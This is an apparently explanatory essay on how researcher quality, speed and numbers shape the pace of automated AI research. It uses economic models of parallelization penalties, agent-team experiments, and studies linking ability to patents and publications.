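Coordination gets harder mainly as the number of people grows. Ten bakers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. If everyone works twice as fast, the number of pairs stays the same and each conversation takes half as long. Better bakers can also skip some conversations, because a baker who understands both yeast and ovens doesn't need to consult an oven specialist.

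Some steps have to happen in sequence. Suppose developing a new loaf takes ten rounds of testing, each with a day of thinking and a day of rising and baking, and each round depends on the result of the last. The project takes 20 days. Extra bakers can share the thinking but can't shorten the baking, so the project takes at least ten days however many join. Bakers who think ten times as fast finish in 11 days. Bakers with good enough judgement to need only five rounds finish in ten days, even at ordinary speed. If they also think faster, they can finish in under ten days, which faster thinking alone can't achieve.

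Queues for shared equipment slow research down whether there are more researchers or each one works faster. Smarter researchers still have to wait, but they learn more from each experiment. In AI research, the shared equipment is the computing power used to run experiments.

Estimates of λ from headcounts may also reflect a fall in average ability as a field recruits more people, which is separate from crowding.

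### Thirty times as many or thirty times as fast

In Davidson and Houlden's example of an automated AI company, λ applies to the number of systems but not to their speed. Having 30 times as many systems therefore makes progress only 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, times as fast, while having systems that think 30 times as fast makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. The company would need about 290 times as many systems to get the same 5.5-fold increase from numbers alone.

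Davidson and Houlden give speed this advantage only in a side calculation. Their main equation applies λ to all research input, including the computing power for experiments, so speed and numbers count equally. They chose a median of 8 for the initial speed-up as a cautious summary of surveys and forecasts, most of which gave 10 to 28.

Higher quality has the same effect as greater speed when one good researcher does in sequence what several weaker ones would do in parallel. In the side calculation, quality then has an exponent of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the number of researchers. If better judgement instead leads everyone to pursue the same few ideas, raising quality is like adding researchers, and both exponents are 0.3. Quality can also help more than speed, because better judgement can reduce the number of experiments a researcher needs, which faster thinking alone does not do.

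*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave quality far more weight than speed or numbers. As Davidson and Houlden report, it estimated that AI systems with superhuman coding ability would speed up research fivefold, and that superhuman AI researchers would speed it up 417-fold. These forecasts are built from judgements about particular kinds of speed-up, so they are weak evidence of how much quality matters.

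### A company with slower and weaker staff

Greenblatt and Lifland offer another way to compare the three in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power but different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
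| Quality of staff | Everyone at today's median | Today's mix | Everyone among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make progress at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should bring a similar gain, and their best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects much less from automation has to explain why losing that much labour would slow research more than gaining it would speed research up, or accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

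They allow for a parallelization penalty that grows with company size. If the exponent is 0.7 below 4,000 employees and 0.3 above, the fivefold increase in staff from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies effective research labor by about three, and so does the fiftyfold increase from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.5 on labour, these figures give a rough estimate of the effect of quality implied by the guess of 20. Raising speed fiftyfold multiplies the rate of progress by 7.1, and raising staff numbers fiftyfold multiplies it by 1.8. Together they make progress about 13 times as fast, so replacing ordinary staff with world-class ones accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. On these assumptions, most of the gain comes from speed.

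Greenblatt and Lifland give several reasons why the two steps might differ, one of which is directly about researcher quality. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to the level of its best, who don't improve. If a few outstanding people do most of the important work, removing them could hurt more than adding thousands like them would help. A more even comparison would make everyone at SlowCorp worse by the gap between a median researcher and a top one, and everyone at AutomatedCorp better by the same amount. AutomatedCorp's best researchers would then be far beyond any human, which makes the intuition harder to trust.

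Gaining and losing time may not have symmetric effects either. People need days to get started on a project, so a week of work may achieve much less than a fiftieth of what a year does. A company also adapts its methods to the staff and computers it has, so it may lose more from a shortage of labour than it gains from a surplus.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that today's position isn't special by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose AI researchers are only as good as the median human one. To these aliens, a normal human company would be what an automated company is to us. They could conclude for the same reasons that more labour would barely help, and they would be wrong if SlowCorp really is ten times slower. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes without evidence that returns run out at today's level, but it can't show that they don't. The thought experiment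 also assumes that AIs doing research would be as varied in their thinking as people.

### A ceiling on parallel work

In these models, a company can reach any speed of progress by adding enough researchers, even if the penalty for working in parallel is severe. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a billion times as many make it 250,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers such unlimited speedups implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test improvements over several rounds.

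Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Effective research input is whichever is smaller, the effort available or the amount that existing technology allows people to divide up and recombine:

effective N = the smaller of N and P

P is the ceiling. Below it, extra researchers help in the usual way. Above it, they add nothing, so λ is in effect zero.

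Better technology can raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell thinks such technology has usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers mattered more than the ceiling. If automation makes the number of researchers grow extremely quickly, P may not keep up.

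Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software raises the number of researchers by 1%, as it does on fixed hardware, and raises P by ρ (rho) per cent. Growth can then accelerate indefinitely only if ρ × r exceeds 1. The last column applies this condition to Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2.

| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens | ρ when r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The usual explosion | 1 or more |
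| More slowly than research input, but faster than ideas get harder to find | A slower explosion | Between 0.83 and 1 |
| Just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of ideas | Faster growth that doesn't accelerate | 0.83 |

If ρ is lower still, growth slows, and because r is so close to 1, a small shortfall makes a large difference. At a ρ of 0.9, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 1.4%, compared with 3.5% when the ceiling has no effect.

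An r above 1 is therefore necessary but no longer sufficient for a software explosion in Trammell's model. Past growth rates are of little use for estimating ρ if the ceiling has rarely been the limit.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine them. AI systems may be much better at this than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

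In this account, making AI systems smarter affects research separately from adding more of them. At the ceiling, λ is zero, so adding researchers can't make up for a lack of quality. If the ceiling limits how many researchers can work at once, better ones still help because each does more. If the limit is instead the length of a sequence of experiments, better researchers help only by needing fewer experiments. Raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, so better researchers may also find ways to raise it for everyone.

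Quality would help less if the copies all made the same mistakes. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and that the biases of today's AI copies are highly correlated. Suppose each researcher estimates how promising an idea is, and any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging a hundred such estimates is as accurate as averaging nine independent ones, and adding more researchers can never make the average more accurate than that of ten independent estimates. Halving everyone's errors, including the shared part, halves the error of the average however many researchers there are. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI systems more varied than human teams, since neural networks are easier to change than brains.

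### Experiments with growing teams of AI agents

Trammell suggests looking for the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers could see when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how far better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time matters because progress in a longer project also slows as ideas get harder to find.

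In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on other problems. They ran as many as 100 copies of a small AI model for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, from speeding up code for graphics chips to formalizing a mathematical proof. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

When the agents worked independently, the first 20 achieved 60 to 94% of the improvement that about 100 did. In a single team with a shared forum, scores tended to rise with team size at first, but fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams that large. On each of those tasks, ten separate teams of ten did 8 to 30% better than one team of 100.

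The forum posts suggest that large teams did worse because agents copied one another's successes. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas through a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach. Appointing a manager worsened results on all three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

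These results support the idea of a ceiling that depends on how agents organize, but they don't give a value for λ or P. Scores out of 100 can't measure the rate of discovery, and some solutions reached the maximum. Wang and colleagues also ran each large team size only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index left out older posts that an agent had already read, so a better forum might have prevented the decline.

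The experiment also offers a rough test of speed against numbers. Letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six gives it about twice as many steps, much as doubling its speed would. On one machine-learning task, this raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Unexpectedly, a team of two agents, each working for six hours, raised it more, by 5.4 points, for the same cost.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found a similar pattern when they spent the same amount on one long-running agent and on four separate agents. On average, the four agents did 10 to 21% better on three of four tasks. They did no better on the fourth, training a small language model, which was the task most like Trammell's. Agents that worked for a long time increasingly stuck to their earlier attempts and made smaller and smaller changes.

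That weakness can be at least partly fixed. In one test, Tan and colleagues let a stalled agent continue, and its score rose by 1.6%. When they instead erased its history and kept only its best solution, the score rose by 4.5% at about half the cost. Current AI systems may therefore face a separate penalty for speed, which Davidson and Houlden's calculation leaves out, but there is no reason to think this penalty is permanent.

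Better coordination helped with language-model training too. Tan and colleagues got the best results from four agents that could see one another's solutions and periodically restarted from the best one. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on a version of the same task divided themselves into three teams, for the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and found seven improvements across different parts of the problem. Coordination methods like these would raise Trammell's ceiling, although neither experiment shows by how much.

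Wang and colleagues also compared numbers with quality by testing their small model against GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, at equal cost. On the mathematical proof, eight teams of ten agents running the small model scored 52.0, while five agents running the stronger model scored 47.9, so about sixteen weak agents could replace each strong one. The small model won four of the eight tasks.

The stronger model gained little from repeated attempts because its results varied little. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N independent attempts is on average roughly

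mean + standard deviation × √(2 × ln N)

Raising the average quality of attempts improves the expected best of N attempts by the same amount whatever N is. Extra attempts help only in proportion to the standard deviation, so they help a consistently good researcher less. In the idea production function, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ however good they are. But the stronger model may be consistent partly because the tasks have a maximum score, which open-ended research does not.

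An agent's quality can also determine whether it can use parallel work at all. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that could run several experiments at once launched three, failed to get any readable results while they ran, and scored zero in all 11 repetitions. More reliable agents would fail this way less often, which would raise λ as well as q. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), dividing a programming project among several agents multiplied the cost but improved the final score only slightly.

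### Star scientists and their colleagues

Economists have studied what happens to other researchers when very able ones arrive, leave or die. If these stars make the people around them better, their own publications understate their value, but the publications overstate it if the stars take jobs, journal space or attention that others would have used.

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided an unusually good test. Soviet mathematicians had had little contact with the West and specialized in different fields from Western ones. In the late 1980s, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated. About 30% settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of the resulting study.

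In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) used records of every mathematics paper from the previous 70 years to compare Americans in fields with many Soviet newcomers to those in fields with few. Few people had expected the collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive and less likely to write an exceptional paper. The weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' students had better careers than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-dominated fields did worse, and their losses outweighed that gain. The newcomers' papers in the United States roughly replaced those that Americans no longer wrote,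 and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much.

The study partly measures competition for jobs and journal space, because universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages. Productivity changes in other countries also depended on how many Soviet mathematicians arrived and how closely each country was tied to the world market for publications. In addition, a count of published papers may miss improvements in the ideas themselves. The study is therefore only limited evidence that adding able researchers barely speeds up discovery, whether they are treated as an increase in quality or in numbers.

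Borjas and Doran summarize other studies that found that stars help the people closest to them. In 2010, Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found that scientists became much less productive after a star co-author died. They cautioned that this measures the effect of losing a collaborator, and that a full account would also include what the rest of the field gained while the star was alive.

Fabian Waldinger studied the departure of leading scientists from Germany under the Nazis. In 2010 he found that doctoral students who lost their supervisors did worse. But in a 2012 study he found that the colleagues who stayed behind did not become less productive.

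The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different people. Co-authors and students work directly with a star and can learn from them, while rivals in the same field compete with the star for jobs and readers. The colleagues Waldinger studied fit neither group well, since people in the same department may not work together, and a departure can open a post for someone else.

AI researchers would compete for computing power instead of professorships, so crowding out may not occur among them on the scale that Borjas and Doran found. They might also gain less from working with a star, because identical copies of an AI system start with the same skills and can teach one another only what they have learned since, while a student can learn skills that the supervisor already has.

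## How much more do the ablest people invent?

Estimating the quality exponent, κ, requires an independent measure of researcher quality, and test scores from childhood or adolescence provide one. Economists and psychologists have matched these scores with patents and publications from decades later. In their data, invention rises steeply with ability, although schooling, family and career choice account for part of the rise.

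### Conscripts and schoolchildren

Finland conscripts most young men, and its army gives them an intelligence test. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) matched those scores with census records and patents. The chance of becoming an inventor rose strongly with parental income, mostly because rich parents had better-educated children. A person's own education accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, and IQ for 16.8%.

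Those shares understate the role of ability, because high scorers are more likely to get an engineering degree and the calculation counts the degree's effect on inventing as an effect of education. A later version, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), estimates that IQ's direct effect on the chance of inventing is almost five times that of having a high-income parent, and that IQ has a further effect through education. The chance of inventing also rose more steeply at the top of the IQ scale than the chance of becoming a doctor or lawyer. The effect of visual and spatial reasoning persisted in comparisons of brothers close in age, so family background is unlikely to explain all of it. But men take the army's test after most of their schooling, so their scores may partly reflect that schooling.

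American data include tests from a much earlier age. In *The Lifecycle of Inventors*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2016) studied 1.2 million people who applied for or received patents between 1996 and 2014. They followed people from birth to adulthood by linking patents to tax records and, for one school district, to test scores (Chetty 2017, *Lost Einsteins*). Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes (Equitable Growth, *Alex Bell et al.: Who becomes an inventor in America?*). Early test scores explained relatively little of this gap; the published estimate for third-grade mathematics, at age eight or nine, is just under a third.

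Patenting was rare across most of the range of third-grade scores and rose sharply near the top, especially among children from rich families. A test at that age reflects less schooling than the Finnish test, but it also predicts adult ability less accurately. This random error makes the link between ability and invention look weaker than it is.

### Differences within the top 1%

School tests can't distinguish among the most able children because too many of them get nearly everything right. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which is following 5,000 gifted Americans over 50 years, therefore gives 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam for students about four years older. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of ability into quarters by their scores. More than 25 years later, the top quarter was clearly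 ahead of the bottom quarter in doctorates, patents and scientific publications.

Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that 2,409 participants held 817 patents between them. Those who later held mathematics or science posts at the top 50 universities had averaged 697 on the mathematics test at 13. A score of 500 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

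Among people with the same level of degree, those who scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, which sorted 1,586 participants by their highest degree to test whether higher scorers invent more simply because they get more degrees. The pattern held for bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, and Lubinski and Benbow add that it remains after controlling for the calibre of the university.

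They also report on two groups in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of the 259 people from a Duke University programme, 9% held at least one patent, as did 15% of the 320 from their own study, compared with about 1% of the general population.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how steeply patenting rises with ability. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability, or 15 IQ points, multiplies the chance of holding a patent by the same factor. People in the top 1 in 10,000 average about four standard deviations above the mean. For them to hold patents at 9 to 15 times the national rate, the factor has to be between 1.8 and 2.1, so the chance of holding a patent roughly doubles with every 15 points.

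However, these groups differ in more than ability. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 graduate students at leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful overall. But Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) gives patent rates of 32.1% for the male graduate students and 17.8% for the men in the top 1 in 10,000. The graduate students had already chosen a technical career and been admitted to train for it, while many in the top 1 in 10,000 had gone into law, medicine or business. Part of the doubling therefore comes from able people being more likely to enter research, rather than from their discovering more once they are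 there.

Schooling also matters among people of similar ability. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012) matched 363 mathematically gifted children who had skipped a grade with 657 who had not. The grade skippers published earlier and had more citations by age 50. But parents and teachers may have chosen unusually driven children to skip a grade, and the matching could miss that difference.

### Olympiad contestants

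Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad are an even more select group. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, traced the careers of about 4,700 teenagers who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations, after controlling for country and year. At that rate, a contestant who scored 40 would later publish about 1.7 times as much as one who scored 20 and receive 2.4 times as many citations.

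All of these teenagers had made a national team, so the differences in output appeared within a group far more select than the top 1%. Many contestants leave mathematics and publish nothing, so the slope again combines two effects, staying in the field and achieving more in it.

### The threshold claim

The threshold hypothesis is the popular view that ability matters only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120. If this is right, κ would be zero for any improvement above that level. Wai and Brown (2021) note in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that many scholars trace the hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford.

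The best-known evidence that a very high IQ adds little to scientific achievement is an anecdote. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 California children for their high IQs. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who had missed the cutoff, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. Their exclusion shows that one childhood test is imprecise. The lack of winners in Terman's group shows very little, because the prize is rare. If one child in a million wins it, and every winner comes from the top 1%, then one gifted child in 10,000 wins, and a group of 1,500 would be expected to contain 0.15 winners.

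Wai and Brown found little consistent evidence for a threshold. Several of the studies that report one used small samples, and they disagree about where it lies. Larger studies and reviews have failed to find one, as did Guilford. Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier research was badly designed for the question. Answering it takes a large sample, a test hard enough to separate people at the top, achievements rare enough that most gifted people lack them, and decades of waiting. If a test gives full marks to everyone with an IQ above 130, for example, ability will appear not to matter above that level.

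Much of this evidence comes from one research group, which recruited its participants through talent searches. However, the review *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* points to the same pattern in random samples of gifted people. The Finnish and Olympiad results come from separate teams and also show no levelling off.

Evidence does support the weaker claim that reasonable ability is necessary for creative achievement but doesn't guarantee it. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between test scores and scientific achievement was 0.19. This means ability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in achievement between people, though that figure is probably too low because the studies relied mainly on people's own reports of their achievements.

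Patenting can rise steeply with ability even when the correlation between the two is low. If 1% of people hold a patent and the chance of holding one doubles with each standard deviation of ability, the correlation is only about 0.07. Most people at every level of ability hold no patent, so ability is a poor guide to who will get one, even though the rate among the ablest is many times the average.

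### Why scientific output is so unequal

IQ scores follow a bell curve by construction, but scientific output is far more unequal. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. If no author has more than 100 papers, this implies that the 6% with ten or more write 45% of all papers. Patents in the Duke group were at least as concentrated, since 91% of its members had none and one had 43.

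Shockley, by then known as a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed an explanation in 1957. Publishing a paper requires several things, and he listed eight:

- finding a good problem
- being able to work on it
- recognizing a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- learning from criticism
- having the determination to submit the paper
- persisting with changes that the journal asks for

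A scientist's output depends on the product of these eight factors, because a weakness at any step holds back everything that depends on it. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 26 times as much (1.5^8). If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the advantage would be only 50%.

Such people are more common if the skills are positively correlated. If the skills are independent, and a person one standard deviation above the median at any skill is 35% better at it, only about one person in 270 million would be at least 50% better than the median at all eight. But an outstanding talent for finding problems can make up for clumsy writing, and about one person in 15,000 would reach a 26-fold advantage through some mixture of strengths.

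Shockley's model also shows how κ could be large. If a researcher has the same skill q at every step, output is proportional to q^8. A 10% gain in general ability therefore more than doubles output, while a 10% gain in the skill needed for a single step raises it by only 10%.

Differences in ability are not the only source of unequal output. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that recognition goes disproportionately to scientists who already have it, and that it brings them grants, students and invitations to collaborate. Two equally able researchers could therefore end up with very different publication lists because one had an early success. Inferring differences in quality from Lotka's law alone would exaggerate them, whereas a score at age 13 at least comes before any scientific reputation.

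### From the slope to a value of κ

IQ only ranks people, so turning the slope into an exponent requires a different scale, one on which "twice as good" has a meaning. Pay is a possible substitute. Studies usually find that people who score one standard deviation higher on tests earn 10 to 20% more. Suppose the figure is 15%, and pay reflects productivity in ordinary work. Then people who are 15% more productive in ordinary work are twice as likely to patent, which implies an exponent of about 5, since 1.15^5 is about 2.

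That exponent is too high if part of the slope comes from who enters research. If entry accounts for half of the effect, each standard deviation of ability makes working researchers about 41% more productive, and the exponent is 2.5. This is still well above 1, because research output varies with ability much more than pay in ordinary jobs does. With q measured this way, a small general improvement in people's abilities would raise discovery by a much larger percentage.

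Comparing individuals can't show whether the parallelization penalty, λ, applies to quality. Two mathematicians in the same field face the same crowding, so its effect cancels out in a comparison of their output. If better researchers also get in one another's way more, κ is lower than these exponents.

### Credit and contribution

κ describes how fast a whole field discovers things, whereas patents and papers record what individuals get credit for. The two can differ greatly when people race. If one baker perfects a recipe in ten months and a rival needs eleven, the first gets the patent and the second gets nothing, but the trade has gained only one month.

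The same problem affects estimates of what great scientists have achieved. The review of gifted education cites a calculation that about a hundred scientists have saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. That total counts every life saved since each discovery. But if a discovery saves a million people a year and someone else would have made it five years later, its discoverer saved five million people, however long it stays in use.

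Racing inflates everyone's credit, but it exaggerates the advantage of able researchers only if they race more or win narrowly more often. Both are plausible in fashionable fields, where many strong researchers pursue the same few problems. The Soviet émigrés Borjas and Doran studied, for instance, published many papers but barely raised the American total. An able researcher who works on a problem nobody else has noticed may bring the discovery forward by decades, but a patent count gives no extra weight to such a discovery.

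The slope relating output to scores is biased upward because high scorers tend to get jobs with better laboratories and stronger collaborators. Whoever got those jobs would have produced some of the output that appears to come from the high scorers' ability.

Counting patents probably understates how much more the ablest people invent. A count gives a minor change to a bottle cap the same weight as the transistor, so it misses part of abler people's advantage if their inventions are more valuable. In the Olympiad data, each additional point is associated with about 1.9% more citations per paper. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, because famous authors attract them too.

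Pay has a different problem, which is that inventors receive little of the value they create. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, found that Finnish inventors receive only 8% of the private gains from their inventions. Entrepreneurs get over 44%, blue-collar workers about 26% and white-collar workers the rest. The private gains are a small part of the total, since customers and other companies also benefit. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations.

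An inventor's pay is therefore far below the value of the invention, but this need not distort comparisons between inventors. If everyone receives 8% of the value, a person whose inventions are worth twice as much still earns twice as much from them. But if companies pay their best and their average inventors similar salaries, pay understates how much more the best ones contribute.

These biases run in both directions and their sizes are uncertain, so the true effect of 15 IQ points on a researcher's contribution could be larger or smaller than a doubling. The effect is unlikely to be zero, even near the top of the human range, because output rises with ability across different countries, tests and kinds of output.

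### Beyond the human range

These data give no direct evidence about researchers who are better than any human. Suppose output doubles with each standard deviation, so that someone four standard deviations above the mean produces 16 times the average. If the doubling continued, someone ten standard deviations above the mean would produce 1,024 times the average. If each standard deviation beyond the fourth instead added only as much output as the fourth did, the same person would produce 64 times the average. Both curves fit the human data equally well.

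The IQ scale also becomes unusable at very high scores. Only about one person in 10^23 would score ten standard deviations above the mean, and far fewer people than that have ever lived, so no test could establish what such a score means. Anyone who forecasts AI research by extending the human slope has to assume both a scale and the shape of the curve along it.

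## How people are selected into research, and what that does to average ability

If the ablest people enter research first, every expansion brings in people weaker than those already there, so average quality (q) falls as the number of researchers (N) rises. For example, a bakery that needs one tester can pick its best baker, but a bakery that needs ten must also pick weaker ones. In headcount data, this fall in quality looks exactly like a parallelization penalty, even if no researchers duplicate each other's work.

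### When the ablest enter first

Suppose ability follows a Pareto distribution, so that the share of people with ability above x is x^(−a). The tail index a measures how quickly people become rarer as ability rises, as τ did for ideas. It must be above 1 for average ability to be finite.

Laboratories hire the N ablest people from a population of P. The weakest person they hire then has an ability of (P/N)^(1/a), because exactly N people are at or above that level. In a Pareto distribution, the average ability of everyone above a cutoff is a/(a − 1) times the cutoff. Multiplying this average by N gives

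total ability = a/(a − 1) × P^(1/a) × N^(1 − 1/a)

The exponents on the population P and the number of researchers N add up to 1, so total ability doubles when both double. It rises by less if only the number of researchers doubles.

When a is 2, total ability is 2 × √(P × N). The table applies this to a town that hires bakers as testers.

| Population | Testers | Ability of the weakest tester | Average ability | Total ability |
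|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 5 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 10 | 20 | 8,000 |

When the number of testers drawn from the same town quadruples, their total ability only doubles. An economist who counted testers without adjusting for ability would estimate a λ of 0.5, even if the testers never duplicated each other's work. If the town also becomes four times as large, average ability stays the same and the apparent penalty for adding testers disappears. Selection therefore lowers output per researcher when a larger share of people go into research, whereas duplication lowers it when the number of researchers grows, even if their share of the population doesn't change.

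How far average ability falls as more people enter research depends on how unequal ability is. Publication counts exaggerate the differences. Lotka's law implies that the share of authors with at least n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n, a tail index of about 1. If ability were that unequal, extra researchers would add almost nothing to total output. If ability instead follows a bell curve and output doubles with every standard deviation of ability, as the data on patents roughly suggest, raising the share of people in research from 1% to 2% lowers average output by 15% and raises total output by 69%.

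In practice, people don't enter research strictly in order of ability, because some very able people prefer other work. Average ability falls only if the newcomers are less able, on average, than existing researchers, which is an empirical question.

### Dividing research spending by a wage

Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for differences in researchers' ability by dividing research spending by graduates' pay. Clancy notes that the result isn't a headcount, because some of the money pays for equipment.

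Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage gives the right number of effective researchers if researchers get weaker on average but graduates as a whole do not. Suppose 100 testers earn $40,000 each, the same as the average graduate, and their employers hire another 100 who are half as good and earn $20,000 each. Spending rises from $4 million to $6 million. Dividing by $40,000 gives 150 effective testers, which is correct because the 100 new testers do the work of 50 original ones.

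Now suppose the newcomers are weaker because college expansion has lowered the average ability of graduates in every occupation by 25%. The average graduate's pay falls to $30,000. Dividing $6 million by $30,000 gives 200, the same as a headcount, so the adjustment misses the whole decline in ability.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, show that this problem is general. Research spending equals researchers' total ability multiplied by the pay for each unit of ability. Dividing it by researchers' average pay cancels out their average ability and leaves only their number. The correct divisor is the pay for one unit of ability, which nobody can calculate without knowing how able researchers are. Because Bloom and colleagues divide by the pay of graduates in general, their count reflects a decline in researchers' average ability relative to other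 graduates, but not a decline that all graduates share.

Whether the estimate of r, the returns to research, is too low or too high depends on whether quality fell or rose. When technology grows steadily and λ is 1, β is the growth rate of research input divided by the growth rate of technology. If researchers became weaker in ways the count misses, research input grew more slowly than it seems, so the true β is lower than the estimate and the true r is higher. If better schooling or health improved all graduates, research input grew faster than it seems, and the true r is lower.

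### How far average ability has fallen

Ekerdt and Wu estimate the decline from people's pay. Their main source is the National Survey of College Graduates, a US government survey that asks people what they mainly do at work. They count graduates in science, engineering and related jobs as researchers if their main activity is research or development, and they use census data to extend the count back to 1960.

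By 2017 the number of American researchers had risen sixfold, and their share of the workforce had risen from 0.6% to 1.4%. Graduates' share of the workforce had grown faster, from 10.5% to 37%, so the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Ekerdt and Wu found similar trends across 18 rich countries between 1980 and 2010.

In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they are at research and how good they are at other graduate jobs. They decide whether to go to college and then which kind of job to take. Two patterns in pay help to identify their abilities:

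- **Inequality among graduates.** If the people who gain most from college go first, expansion adds graduates who gain less, and graduates' pay becomes more unequal. It did become more unequal, both for researchers and for others.
- **The pay of people who switch.** Those who move between research and other work are probably close to indifferent between the two. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers who were about to leave earned about 8% less than those who stayed. Other graduates who were about to enter research earned about 20% more than those who did not.

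The pay of people who switch suggests that research attracts able graduates, and that the researchers closest to leaving are weaker than average.

Ekerdt and Wu conclude that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In their 2026 update, the fall is 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Almost all of the decline comes from the expansion of college. Graduates' choice between research and other work slightly raised average ability, because research took a smaller and more select share of them.

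A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. In Ekerdt and Wu's figures, the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year while productivity growth held steady at 1.5%, so growth per researcher fell by 2.6% a year. Weaker researchers account for about 46% of that decline. Removing their effect lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93 and raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just above the usual explosion threshold.

That result depends heavily on how fast research input grew. A sixfold increase over 57 years is 3.1% a year, not 2.6%. The effective number of researchers, as estimated by Bloom and colleagues, grew faster, rising 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year. The table applies the same 1.2% annual fall in ability to all three measures, which for the last row assumes that ability also fell at that rate before 1960.

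| Measure of research input | Share of falling research productivity due to selection | r before the correction | r after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers growing by 2.6% a year | 46% | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Researchers growing sixfold in 57 years | 37% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
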